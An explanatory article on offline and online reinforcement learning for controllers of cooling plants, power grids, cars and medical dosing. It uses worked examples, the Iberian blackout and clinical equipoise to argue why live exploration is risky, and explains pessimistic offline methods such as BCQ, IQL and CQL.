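# Learning from historical data or by live exploration: the safety of learned controllers in power, transport and health care

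## How a controller learns from records or from trial and error

A controller is a rule that maps observations of a system to the next action, such as a valve setting, a steering angle or a drug dose. For most of engineering history, people wrote these rules by hand, using physics and experience. A learned controller gets its rule from data. Some designers use records of how operators, clinicians, drivers or older machines ran the system. Others let the controller act on the system and adjust its rule according to the results. Trial and error in a power grid, a vehicle or a hospital exposes equipment or people to actions whose effects nobody yet knows, so the choice of data source affects safety as well as technical design.

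Most work on the subject uses reinforcement learning, which trains a controller to maximise a numerical reward summed over a sequence of decisions. Researchers in that field call the controller a policy.

### A cooling plant in the vocabulary of the field

For example, the controller of a plant that chills water for a large building might set the water flow to low or high every five minutes. Low flow saves pumping power immediately, but on a hot afternoon it lets the building warm up, so the chillers have to work harder later to cool it.

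The *state* is the information available to the controller when it decides, here the water temperatures, the weather and which machines are running. The *action* is the flow setting. The *reward* is a number that scores the five minutes after the action. Here it is the negative of the energy used, so using less energy earns a higher score. A *policy* determines which action to take in each state. It can be a simple rule, such as "high flow whenever the returning water is above 13 degrees", or a neural network that turns fifty sensor readings into a setting.

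*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment firm Trane ran at a university and at a mixed-use commercial building. Its state had 50 measurements, its action had 12 components, and its reward was minus the energy consumed in each five-minute step. The team set limits on comfort and equipment separately from the reward, as 59 constraints on the actions and 24 on later sensor readings, partly because they found it very hard to get anyone to put a price on a violation.

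The goal of training fits on one line. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial that much later work builds on, write it in essentially this form:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴴr_H ]

The value of a policy π is the total reward it earns on the plant over the first step and H further steps, with later rewards counted slightly less, averaged over all the weather and occupancy that might occur. The best policy is the one with the highest average. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. At γ = 0.99 per five-minute step, energy saved an hour from now counts for about 89% as much as energy saved immediately, and energy saved this time tomorrow counts for under 6%. Luo and colleagues dropped discounting and used a fixed look-ahead period, partly because facility managers found that easier to understand.

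The *value of an action*, written Q(s, a), is the same discounted sum when the controller takes action a in state s now and follows its policy from then on. Suppose that high flow on a hot afternoon uses 12 units of energy in the first interval and 10 in each of the next two, while low flow uses 8, then 14, then 13. (These figures are invented, and they ignore everything after the third interval and any later change of flow.) If energy use counts as negative reward and γ = 0.9, the value of high flow is −12 − 9 − 8.1 = −29.1, and the value of low flow is −8 − 12.6 − 10.5 = −31.1. High flow is the better choice even though it uses 50% more energy in the first interval. With γ below two-thirds, low flow would be better.

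A *log* is a stored record in which each line holds a state, an action, a reward and the next state. For example, at 14:05 the returning water was at 13 degrees, the flow was low, the system used 8 units during the interval, and at 14:10 the water was at 14 degrees. The *behaviour policy* is whoever or whatever chose the recorded actions, and it can be poor or even unknown. *Learning from the Test* (2026) lists random exploration, hand-written rules, human experts and previously trained agents as possibilities. At the two buildings it was a rule-based program, the Sequence of Operations, which had left less than a year of records. In a hospital, the log would be past patients' treatment histories, and the behaviour policy would be their physicians.

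### The loop with live actions, and with a log

Learning on the live plant runs in a circle:

1. The controller reads the state.
2. It sets the flow. Usually it picks the setting with the higher estimated value, and now and then it picks the other one to find out what that does.
3. The plant responds, and five minutes later the meters supply a reward and a new state.
4. The learning algorithm uses this new line of experience to correct its value estimates, and with them the policy.

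*Online exploration* means picking the less promising setting in order to learn from it. A controller has to try low flow on a hot afternoon to get live evidence about it, but trying it too often would waste energy and annoy the tenants. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) treat this tension between gathering information and using it as central to online learning.

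When a controller learns from records, the log replaces the plant. The algorithm draws a stored line instead of waiting five minutes for a new one, and the action in that line is whatever the behaviour policy chose at the time. The algorithm only has to correct its estimates. *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel, 2005) describes a simple version called fitted Q iteration, which can be followed using the invented figures above.

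On the first pass, an ordinary regression learns to predict the recorded reward from the recorded state and action. Low flow looks better, at −8 against −12. On the second pass, the target for each line becomes its recorded reward plus γ times the best value the first model predicts for the recorded next state. The values now cover two intervals, and low flow still leads narrowly, at −20.6 against −21. The third pass adds the third interval, and low flow falls behind. Each further pass extends the horizon by one step, and the finished policy picks the flow with the higher final value.

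The calculation doesn't change the speed of any pump, but it needs predictions for both flow settings in every next state, including settings that no operator ever tried there. A lot of later research addresses this weakness, often through pessimism, which means scoring an action lower when the log holds little evidence about it.

Many algorithms fall between the two loops. They keep a growing store of past experience, some of it from older versions of the policy, and train on all of it while the newest version keeps acting. They are usually called "off-policy" because they can learn from actions that the current policy did not choose. Offline learning is stricter, as Levine and colleagues define it: the dataset is complete before training starts, and the policy is used on the system only after training ends.

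### Where the data come from, and whether the policy keeps changing

The word "offline" causes confusion because control engineers often use it in a second sense, for any method that finishes learning before the controller is put into operation. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses it in roughly this way. It describes data collection and training as typically separate from operation in offline learning, while online learning updates the model or policy during operation. A flow policy that learned from a million trials in a simulator and was then frozen counts as offline learning in this sense, but not under the definition in Levine and colleagues, because the policy produced its own experience.

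It helps to ask about the source of the data and about continued updating separately. The cooling plant could fall into any of these cells:

| Source of the training data | Policy frozen before use | Policy keeps changing in use |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Engineers train once on last year's records | Engineers retrain every night on a log that grows by a day |
| Simulator | The policy learns by trial and error in a model of the plant, then stays fixed | The policy starts from the simulator and adjusts to the real plant |
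| Live plant | A month of trials, after which engineers fix the policy | Trials go on for as long as the plant runs |

The source of the data determines whether anyone had to try untested actions on the real system. Whether the policy keeps updating determines how long a safety test stays valid, because each retraining produces a somewhat different controller from the one tested. A frozen policy avoids this problem but becomes less suited to the plant as the plant changes.

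The system of Luo and colleagues combined learning from records with live exploration. Engineers retrained its value model every day on data through the most recent day. With one record every five minutes, each day added only about 300 examples. The controller also occasionally took exploratory actions, chosen from those it predicted would respect the constraints. The team described this as a form of policy improvement on the real system, and over time favoured the controller's own varied data over the more uniform records of the old program. In two live tests of three months each, the system used about 9% and 13% less energy than Trane's rule-based controllers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses these tests as its case for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but notes that they are not a broad, lasting rollout. The survey leaves out Google's better-known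 data-centre cooling, pending a public primary source that establishes that the controller used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control.

Designers have four sources of experience to draw on:

- **Logs** record what happened under some earlier behaviour policy, and using them requires no new action on the system.
- **Simulators** compute what would follow from an action, so that an algorithm can try any setting in any state without warming a real building.
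- **Limited live trials** take a restricted set of new actions on the real system, within bounds that engineers or clinicians fix beforehand.
- **Mixtures** combine these, most often by training on a log first and then refining the policy with live experience.

Some methods combine learning from records with live trial and error. Offline-to-online learning, the subject of *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), trains a policy on a log and then fine-tunes it live. The transition can fail when the value estimates diverge. In *growing-batch* learning, which *Knowledge Transfer from Teachers to Learners in Growing-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examines on simulated control tasks, each policy gathers data, and the next is trained on everything gathered so far. This is attractive for a plant or a hospital because people can inspect each new policy before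 it acts.

No source of data makes a controller safe by itself. Schoellig and colleagues tabulate the guarantees of each family of methods. They list no intrinsic guarantee for reinforcement learning without an explicit model of the system, whether the data come from the real system, a simulator or a fixed dataset.

### Copying the record or trying to beat it

A simpler way to use a log is *imitation learning*, which ignores the rewards and copies the actions. The algorithm treats the recorded action in each state as correct and trains the policy to reproduce it. The resulting policy may be quite good if a skilled operator ran the plant, but it will also copy the operator's bad habits, such as leaving the flow on high all night.

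Offline reinforcement learning uses the rewards to look for better control than the record shows. Liu's course notes, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the main reason this can work, which is that the algorithm can join good parts of different histories. Suppose that on Monday the operator cooled the building efficiently in the morning but wasted energy after lunch. On Tuesday the morning went badly, but the building reached the same midday state and the operator cooled it efficiently in the afternoon. No single day in the log shows both an efficient morning and an efficient afternoon. Fitted Q iteration can still find that combination, because it uses the value of the midday state, learned from Tuesday afternoon, to estimate the value of Monday's morning actions.

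Imitation cannot make this connection. A designer can improve it somewhat by copying only the days with the best totals, which Liu describes as primitive but often a strong baseline. The result is still limited to what happened on those days. Offline reinforcement learning can make the connection, but a policy that departs from the record relies on estimates of what would have happened, and a fixed log supplies no new data to correct a wrong estimate. Taking that risk gains little if the people who produced the record were already close to the best achievable.

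### From "batch" to "offline"

Learning control from a fixed set of records is older than its present name. In 2005, Ernst and colleagues showed that action values can be found through a series of regressions on recorded transitions, using ensembles of decision trees. They credit the underlying idea to Ormoneit and Sen (2002). They also drew a distinction that the field inherited. An on-line learner acts as it learns and can revise its policy at every step, while a *batch mode* learner receives a set of four-item records and produces a policy from them all at once. This distinction combines where the data come from with whether the policy keeps being updated, which may have led to some of the later confusion.

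The term "batch" was ambiguous because it also described algorithms that collect a batch of data, update, and then collect another. So by 2012 researchers were distinguishing "pure" from "growing" batch learning.

Standard deep reinforcement learning methods can reuse stored experience, but they can fail when they learn only from a log, without live interaction. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) showed that two widely used algorithms, DQN and DDPG, could not learn from a fixed batch unless its data resembled what the current policy would have produced. The paper traced the failure to extrapolation error, meaning wrong value estimates for actions that the data did not support, and proposed a method that keeps the policy's actions close to those in the batch.

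Levine and colleagues reviewed this line of work in 2020 and chose the term "offline" because "batch" was ambiguous. They argued that the need for live interaction was one of the biggest obstacles to wider use of reinforcement learning, and that large datasets might improve decision-making as they had improved image and speech recognition. They also took the popularity of simulators in robotics and driving as a sign of how deficient offline methods still were, because fewer teams would take the trouble to build a detailed simulator if existing data sufficed.

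By 2026 the division is standard. Chen and colleagues organise their monograph around three ways of collecting data: a simulator that the learner can query at will, online interaction, and a static dataset generated by one or more behaviour policies. For each, they ask how many samples a learner needs to come within a given distance of the best policy. Their most precise answers are for problems with finitely many states and actions, such as the plant with two flow settings if its temperatures were grouped into a few coarse bands. They report that much remains unresolved for larger problems, where a learner must generalise to states it has never seen.

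## Why trial and error is hard to justify on live systems

When a controller explores in a power grid, a car or a hospital, a bad choice can do far more harm than losing a few points in a computer game. Some of that harm is permanent, useful data arrive slowly, the worst failures are rare, and the people at risk have often never agreed to take part.

### How small risks add up

A plant that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. Suppose that 1% of them are exploratory, and that one exploratory action in a thousand does damage. (Both rates are only illustrations.) Over a year this gives:

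288 × 365 × 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 1.05

So the plant has about one damaging event a year, although the controller explores fewer than three times a day. If the events are independent, the plant has about a 35% chance of avoiding one in a given year. A firm running the same controller at 100 plants would average two events a week.

Engineers could explore a tenth as often and expect one damaging event a decade, but the controller would also collect a tenth of the new evidence. They could restrict it to milder actions, which should lower the damage rate. But nobody knows the damage rate before exploration starts. If one exploratory action in fifty caused damage, instead of one in a thousand, the same plant would have 21 damaging events a year.

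How much an event matters depends on whether the system recovers. An office building that gets too warm one afternoon will be fine the next morning, and the controller can try again, but a compressor that has run without oil will stay damaged. In a survey of learning robots in *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) write that every real attempt takes time, equipment, energy and human supervision. They add that a failure can leave a robot in a state from which its original plan cannot continue. In a simulator, the algorithm would restart after such a failure.

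Theorists often assume ergodicity, which means roughly that the system keeps returning to all its states whatever policy is running, so early mistakes do not affect the long-run average. The assumption fails if a mistake destroys a transformer or kills a patient, because the system cannot return to its earlier state. *Escaping Offline Pessimism* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) relies on ergodicity to analyse a cautious exploration method, yet it begins by calling training from scratch in safety-critical settings "prohibitively dangerous" and mentions high-speed collisions and unrecoverable states.

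### Data arrive at the speed of the plant

An algorithm can run a simulator faster than real time, but it can collect data from a live system only as fast as that system operates. In *NeoRL*, a 2022 set of test problems for offline learning, Qin, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a city power network that can respond every five minutes. Dividing a year of its history into week-long sequences yields about 52 of them.

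A year of live operation contains only one summer and one winter. If a controller tries a new setting during a heat wave and the result is ambiguous, it may have to wait until the following summer to try again. Faster computers don't shorten that wait. Running the controller at more plants provides more data each season, but every extra plant adds exploratory actions and the damage they cause.

*Learned urban driving* (2019), a post by the British self-driving company Wayve, draws the same contrast for cars. DeepMind could generate huge amounts of experience in simulation for AlphaStar, its game-playing system, and OpenAI could do so for a robot that manipulated objects for hours unattended. Wayve did not expect this approach to work for most real-world problems.

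When data arrive slowly, mistakes also take longer to discover. A flow setting may cut this month's energy bill while wearing out a bearing that fails next year. By then the controller has used the setting thousands of times and received a good reward each time.

### Rare failures and the 3/p rule

Even a long run without an accident may say little about rare accidents. Suppose that a controller fails on each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs a clean run so long that a controller failing at rate p would manage it only 5% of the time:

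(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Showing with 95% confidence that a controller fails at most once in a thousand trials therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A controller exactly at that limit would fail three times on average in a test of that length.

For the plant above, it would take about 3,000 harmless exploratory actions to show that fewer than one in a thousand does damage. At 2.88 actions a day, that is almost three years. Limiting damage to no more than about one event a century would require a rate near one in 100,000, and testing for that rate on a single plant would take about 285 years, during which the plant would be exposed to the actions whose safety is in doubt.

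Road deaths are rarer still. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, uses the American rate for 2013 of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

That is the best case, because one death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles under their formula for tests that include failures. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, would take 8.8 billion miles if the cars were about as safe as human drivers. The same fleet would need 400 years to drive that far, and about 96 people would die during the measurement.

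Injuries are much easier to measure than deaths. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the 3/p rule requires about 3.9 million miles without an injury. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015, with 11 crashes and no deaths. Test driving can therefore produce good evidence about common accidents long before it produces any evidence about fatal ones. Kalra and Paddock concluded that driving alone could not establish how safe cars were, in terms of deaths and injuries, before they went on sale.

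Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, complained that the RAND report cited neither of two aerospace papers, by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini, that had made the same argument almost a quarter of a century earlier. Another contributor to the thread objected that the RAND calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Engineers would take many precautions in building such a car, so the contributor thought it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the evidence they already have. The contributor still found such simple calculations useful for exposing overoptimistic claims.

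The objection is a good one for a carefully engineered car, where earlier evidence might replace some of the test miles. It is weaker for a controller that learns from scratch, because there is little earlier evidence about a policy that does not exist yet. If the controller keeps learning, the count of failure-free trials must, strictly, restart with every update, because the 3/p rule assumes that p, the probability of failure, is the same on every trial.

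### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost electricity, and power took up to 16 hours to return in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a trade-press summary of the official report. An expert panel of 49 people, mostly from grid operators and regulators, traced the blackout to a combination of weaknesses in conventional voltage control, protection settings and operating practice. No learned controller caused it, but the findings matter for exploration because they show how quickly a voltage problem can become impossible to correct.

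Voltage on a grid depends partly on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between the network and its equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to the electricity they produced, regardless of the voltage. When such a plant cut its output, it also absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose.

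From 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts (MW), and the voltage climbed at many points on the network. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from the association of Europe's transmission operators, gives the sequence that followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, and the grid loses 355 MW of generation |
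| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip, with a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces start to trip, with a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco are out of service |

Each trip removed plants that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and caused the next trip. The whole sequence took 24 seconds. Automatic emergency plans disconnected customers as designed, but they could not stop the collapse because their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation, which lowers frequency, and the problem here was excess voltage.

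Operators could not react in time either. Spain had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but operators switched them by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and operators had no time to connect the rest.

A controller that acts every five minutes would have made at most one decision during those 24 seconds. If its own exploratory action had started the cascade, it would have received the bad reward only after the grid had gone down. A human supervisor would have had little more chance to step in.

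A controller also could not have relied on the official voltage limits to judge how much room it had. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of the panel's earlier factual report, puts the voltage on the grid side of the Granada transformer at 417.9 kilovolts when its overvoltage protection acted. Spain's upper limit for that part of the network was 435 kilovolts, and even Portugal's stricter limit was 420. The panel later found that many plants had protection settings that departed from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs. Rooftop solar panels, most of which grid operators could neither see nor control, also disconnected as the voltage rose. A learning algorithm would have had no data on these two weaknesses until it encountered them.

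Even familiar actions had side effects that day. In the half hour before the collapse, Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure to reduce oscillations on the network, which worked but also raised the voltage. The panel also found that rapid changes of set-point (the output a plant is told to deliver) at plants with a fixed power ratio caused rapid changes of voltage, sometimes comparable to switching grid equipment in or out. A controller that explores by trying new set-points makes the same kind of change, but with effects nobody has yet measured.

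Grid operators therefore have good reason to refuse such experiments. Qin and colleagues, drawing on their own industrial projects, report that safety requirements on many real systems rule out strongly exploratory policies, and that the policies in use barely vary their actions. Automatic control that engineers can design and test before the grid depends on it does not raise the same objection. Power Magazine reports that the panel recommended automatic control of the shunt reactors, along with renewable plants that respond to voltage and smoother changes in output.

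### A car that learned on a real road

Exploration on a real vehicle worked once, on a small scale. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a car to follow a lane by trial and error and presented this as the first use of deep reinforcement learning to drive a real car. They wanted an alternative to copying human drivers, because nobody can collect an expert example of every situation a car may meet.

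The car was a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric vehicle weighing 500 kilograms, and the road was 250 metres long. A neural network received images from one forward-facing camera, along with the speed and steering angle, and chose a steering angle and a target speed. The reward was forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver took over, so the value of a state was roughly the distance the car would travel before a takeover.

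The team explored by adding random noise to the network's choices. More varied noise covered more situations but made the car harder for the safety driver to anticipate, so the engineers had to balance the two. After each takeover, the driver moved the car back to the centre of the lane while the algorithm updated the network. When another driver wanted to use the road, the team could end the episode and restore the network to its earlier state.

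The team had already solved much of the learning problem in simulation. It used simulated country roads to choose the algorithm, the learning rates and the amount of noise, and the algorithm reliably learned to follow a lane there within 10 episodes. The network on the real car still started from random values. It learned the task in a handful of episodes, which took under 20 minutes according to NVIDIA's *Teaching a Self-Driving Car to Follow a Lane in Under 20 Minutes*. NVIDIA, which supplied the onboard computer, quotes the developers as saying that the road was private and that the automation switched off as soon as the driver touched the brake, throttle or steering, or pressed the emergency stop.

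The safety in this experiment came from the driver and the road. The driver took over at each dangerous moment, so the algorithm could learn to avoid crashes without having one. The driver could end automatic control by touching the brake or the steering, whereas the cascade in Spain left operators too little time to switch in a reactor. The driver had also agreed to be there. The task was narrow. Kendall and colleagues pointed out that a car rewarded for distance might learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain, and left that problem for later work.

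Wayve, which Kendall had co-founded in 2017, soon moved to copying human drivers. By December 2019 it had trained a system on 30 hours of human driving and tested it for 35 kilometres on two urban routes that were not in the training data. In its post, the company explained the choice mostly in terms of efficiency, because field tests took a lot of time and planning and it wanted to learn as much as possible from each hour in the car. A recorded human drive gives the algorithm an acceptable action at every moment, whereas a takeover shows only that something went wrong.

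Safety also became a reason to avoid trial and error once Wayve's cars left the private road. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* describes the London streets where the company was driving by 2020, with parked cars on both sides and pedestrians stepping out with little or no warning. A safety driver there may not have time to intervene when an experiment goes wrong, and the pedestrians have not consented to take part.

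Wayve's 2019 post still listed takeovers among the useful signals for learning and argued that a robust policy needs both demonstrations and mistakes. But a takeover can occur when a car is driving as well as it can, with no noise deliberately added to its steering. The University of Cambridge's *Wayve autonomous car* reports that the company now trains its models on tens of petabytes of real-world data from its safety drivers and tests them on roads and in simulation.

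### Equipoise and consent in medicine

Hospitals sometimes assign treatments at random in clinical trials, and medical ethics sets two main conditions for doing so. *Equipoise* means real uncertainty about which treatment is better. If doctors already know that one drug works better, randomly giving some patients the other sacrifices their health for information. *Informed consent* means that patients agree to take part after learning the study's purpose, its risks, the alternatives and how random assignment will affect their treatment. They can refuse, or leave later, and still receive ordinary care.

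If a controller sets the dose of a blood-pressure drug every four hours for each patient in a full 20-bed intensive care unit, and explores on 1% of its decisions, it will give about 440 exploratory doses a year. Each is a dose that the controller rates below another available one, so by its own estimates there is no equipoise.

Equipoise depends on what the medical profession knows, and the controller may have much less information. A small difference between its estimates for two doses may be noise, but that alone does not establish equipoise. An untrained controller's estimates are equally uncertain for every dose, including some that any pharmacist would recognise as lethal. This uncertainty is relevant only where informed clinicians share it, and a question that divides them is a good subject for a proper trial.

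Consent is a separate obstacle. A patient who accepts ordinary treatment expects the doctor to choose what seems best for that patient. An exploratory dose mainly benefits future patients, by improving the controller, and the person receiving it has not agreed to that. A general sentence on an admission form would not be enough, because it would not tell the patient which doses the controller might try or how dangerous they could be. Many people in intensive care are also too ill to decide for themselves, so relatives have to decide for them or special legal rules have to apply.

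An approved trial deals with these objections before anyone receives a random treatment. An ethics committee reviews the plan, which limits the treatments to those that clinicians consider defensible, excludes patients for whom one of them is clearly wrong, and sets out who will watch for harm and when the trial must stop. Patients or their representatives give consent, unless the committee waives it under strict conditions. These trials do randomise, and some change the odds of receiving each treatment as results come in, but they follow rules that the committee has seen. A controller that explores during routine care has no such plan.

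Power grids and public roads have no equivalent of individual consent. A household cannot leave the shared grid during an experiment, and the operator of a test car cannot get a signature from everyone it passes. Regulators and operators have to decide on these people's behalf, and they would be approving actions whose risks, by the 3/p rule, nobody could have measured in advance.

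## How learning from records works and what safety it buys

Training on a log avoids the question of who may approve an experiment. But the algorithm still has to estimate the value of actions that never appear in the log, and if it picks the action with the highest estimate, it tends to pick the one whose value it overestimates most.

### Why the largest guessing error wins

Suppose that in some state of the cooling plant there are ten pump settings that no operator ever used, and that all ten are in fact equally good. The value model has to guess their values from other settings and other states. Let each guess be off by an independent, normally distributed error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. No single guess is biased, but the algorithm takes the highest of the ten, and the highest error is on average well above zero:

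E[max(ε₁, ε₂, …, ε₁₀)] ≈ 1.54

The chosen setting therefore looks about 1.5 better than it is, or 2.5 better with 100 unrecorded settings instead of ten. Good data on another setting offer little protection. Even if a recorded setting is better than the unrecorded ones by 1, and the model's estimate of it is exact, at least one of the ten guesses will exceed that estimate 82% of the time.

Industrial controllers usually face far more than ten untried actions. A controller for 11 cooling units, each with a fan and a valve, sets 22 numbers at once. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be over 4 million combinations, and a log of 180,000 lines would miss at least 95% of them.

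Repeated updates then spread the error. Each pass of fitted Q iteration builds on the best value predicted for the next state, so an overrated setting at 14:10 raises the value of whatever the operator did at 14:05, and on the next pass it raises the value of the action at 14:00. If every state has ten such settings, and each pass brings new errors of the same size, the overestimate b grows like this:

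b(next pass) = γ · (b + 1.54)

At γ = 0.99, the error in the estimated values is about 1.5 after one pass, 15 after ten and 97 after a hundred, and it levels off near 152. By then, even the estimates for well-recorded actions are badly wrong. A real neural network's errors are not independent and vary in size, so its estimates may stay closer to the truth than this or may grow without limit.

A controller on the live plant would try the overrated setting, get a disappointing reward and lower its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that such errors can even be useful online, because they lead the controller to try actions it knows little about. To show what happens without live correction, they trained two copies of the same algorithm on the same stream of data from a simulated hopping robot, with only one copy choosing the actions. The copy that didn't act performed much worse in every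 trial, and its value estimates diverged while the other copy's stayed stable. When the algorithm learned from a million steps of expert control instead, it quickly abandoned the expert's actions for others it had overrated.

### Keeping to the recorded actions

A direct remedy is to forbid actions that the log does not support. Fujimoto and colleagues restricted the maximum in the update target to actions recorded in the next state:

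target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), taken over actions a′ that the log contains in s′

A plant with fifty sensors almost never returns to exactly the same state, so a controller can rarely look up which actions were recorded there. Batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) instead learns to generate actions like those in the records. One neural network proposes n actions that the behaviour policy might plausibly have taken in the current state. Another adjusts each proposal by at most Φ, and BCQ takes the one with the highest estimated value. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, BCQ imitates the behaviour policy, but with a very large n and a wide Φ it becomes ordinary Q-learning and makes the same errors.

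Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, for a system without randomness and a log of unbroken runs, the restricted update finds a policy at least as good as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. In a random system, exact evaluation may require unlimited data. In their simulated tests, BCQ matched or beat the behaviour policy on every task, even when that policy acted at random 30% of the time. However, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reported that the batch methods of the time failed to outperform the behaviour policy when the log came from a single such policy. This matters for industry because one old controller has often produced the whole log.

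Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) by Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, never uses the value of an unrecorded action during training. It estimates the value V(s) of a state from the recorded actions alone, but gives more weight to the better ones. It does this with a lopsided squared error:

loss = |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

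The term 1(u < 0) equals 1 when the recorded action is worse than V(s), and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, better and worse actions get equal weight, so V(s) is the plain average. At τ = 0.7, better actions get a weight of 0.7 and worse ones 0.3, which pulls V(s) upwards.

On the hot afternoon at the cooling plant, high flow was worth −29.1 and low flow −31.1. If the log contains both equally often, V(s) is −30.1 at τ = 0.5, −29.7 at τ = 0.7 and −29.3 at τ = 0.9. As τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches −29.1, the value of the best recorded action, but can't exceed it. The method then uses r + γV(s′) as the target for Q.

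IQL obtains a policy by copying the recorded actions, weighting each line by exp(w · (Q(s, a) − V(s))). With w = 1, a high-flow line in the example counts 7.4 times as much as a low-flow line. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) explains that w sets the balance between copying the behaviour policy and always taking the best-rated action. IQL remains in common use. *HOFLON* (2025), on starting up industrial processes, describes it as a way to avoid distribution shift, and *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) builds a new offline method on its value estimates, with τ typically at 0.7.

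### Marking down doubtful values

Other methods leave every action available but lower the values of those with little support. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added one term to the usual training error:

minimise α · (E_π[Q(s, a)] − E_b[Q(s, a)]) + ½ · E[(Q(s, a) − target)²]

Here π is the new policy, b is the behaviour policy, and α sets the strength of the correction. The added term pushes down the values of actions that the new policy favours and pushes up those that the behaviour policy took. If the model stores a separate value for each state and action, setting the derivative to zero gives the result of one update:

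Q(s, a) = target − α · (π(a|s) / b(a|s) − 1)

Suppose the operators chose high flow 5% of the time in some state and low flow 95% of the time, while the new policy would choose each half the time. The ratio of the new policy's probability to the operators' is 10 for high flow, so its value falls by 9α. The ratio for low flow is about 0.53, so its value rises by 0.47α. The policy's average value falls by about 4.3α. High flow can still have the higher value, but only if its recorded rewards exceed those for low flow by enough to overcome the penalty.

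Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α, the policy's estimated average value is, with high probability, no higher than its true value in any recorded state. The estimate for a single action can still be too high, as it may be for low flow here. The required α shrinks as data accumulate. For simplicity, the proof also assumes that every action has some probability under the recorded behaviour in each recorded state, so it does not cover actions that nobody ever took. In simulated tests, the method often achieved two to five times the reward of earlier offline methods, and it adds fewer than 20 lines of code to a standard algorithm.

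An ensemble allows a more selective penalty. Engineers train N value models on the same log from different random starting points. The models tend to agree about well-recorded actions, because the data determine the answer, and to scatter where they have to guess. The learner uses the lowest of their estimates:

target = r + γ · min Q_j(s′, a′), taken over the models j = 1, …, N

This works roughly like subtracting a multiple of the models' disagreement from their average. If the errors are independent and normal, the lowest of ten estimates is 1.54 standard deviations below the average, the same distance by which the highest of ten guesses overshot. With 500 models, the distance is about 3 standard deviations. Where the models agree, as they may on an untried pump setting between two familiar ones, the estimate drops very little, so the policy can depart from the record.

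Models with the same design and the same data can also agree on a wrong answer. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) reports that a method relying only on the networks' lowest estimate needed 200 to 500 networks on simulated hopping tasks, but fewer than 50 with a training term that made the networks less alike. Researchers are still developing the approach. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, credits this diversity with better uncertainty estimates.

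### What theory guarantees

Pessimism has a mathematical justification as well as good test results. For a single decision, suppose that the true value Q(a) of each action lies within a known margin Γ(a) of its estimate Q̂(a). A pessimistic learner picks the action â with the highest value of Q̂ − Γ. For any other action a,

Q(â) ≥ Q̂(â) − Γ(â) ≥ Q̂(a) − Γ(a) ≥ Q(a) − 2Γ(a)

The learner therefore does at most 2Γ(a) worse than it would have done with a. This bound does not depend on the margins of the other actions, so if the best action is well recorded, the bound stays small even when thousands of alternatives are poorly recorded. A learner that maximises Q̂ lacks this protection, because its possible loss includes the margin of whichever action it overrated.

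When states and actions are few enough to count, *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) sets a margin proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times a given action was logged in a given state. An action logged 400 times has a tenth of the margin of one logged four times.

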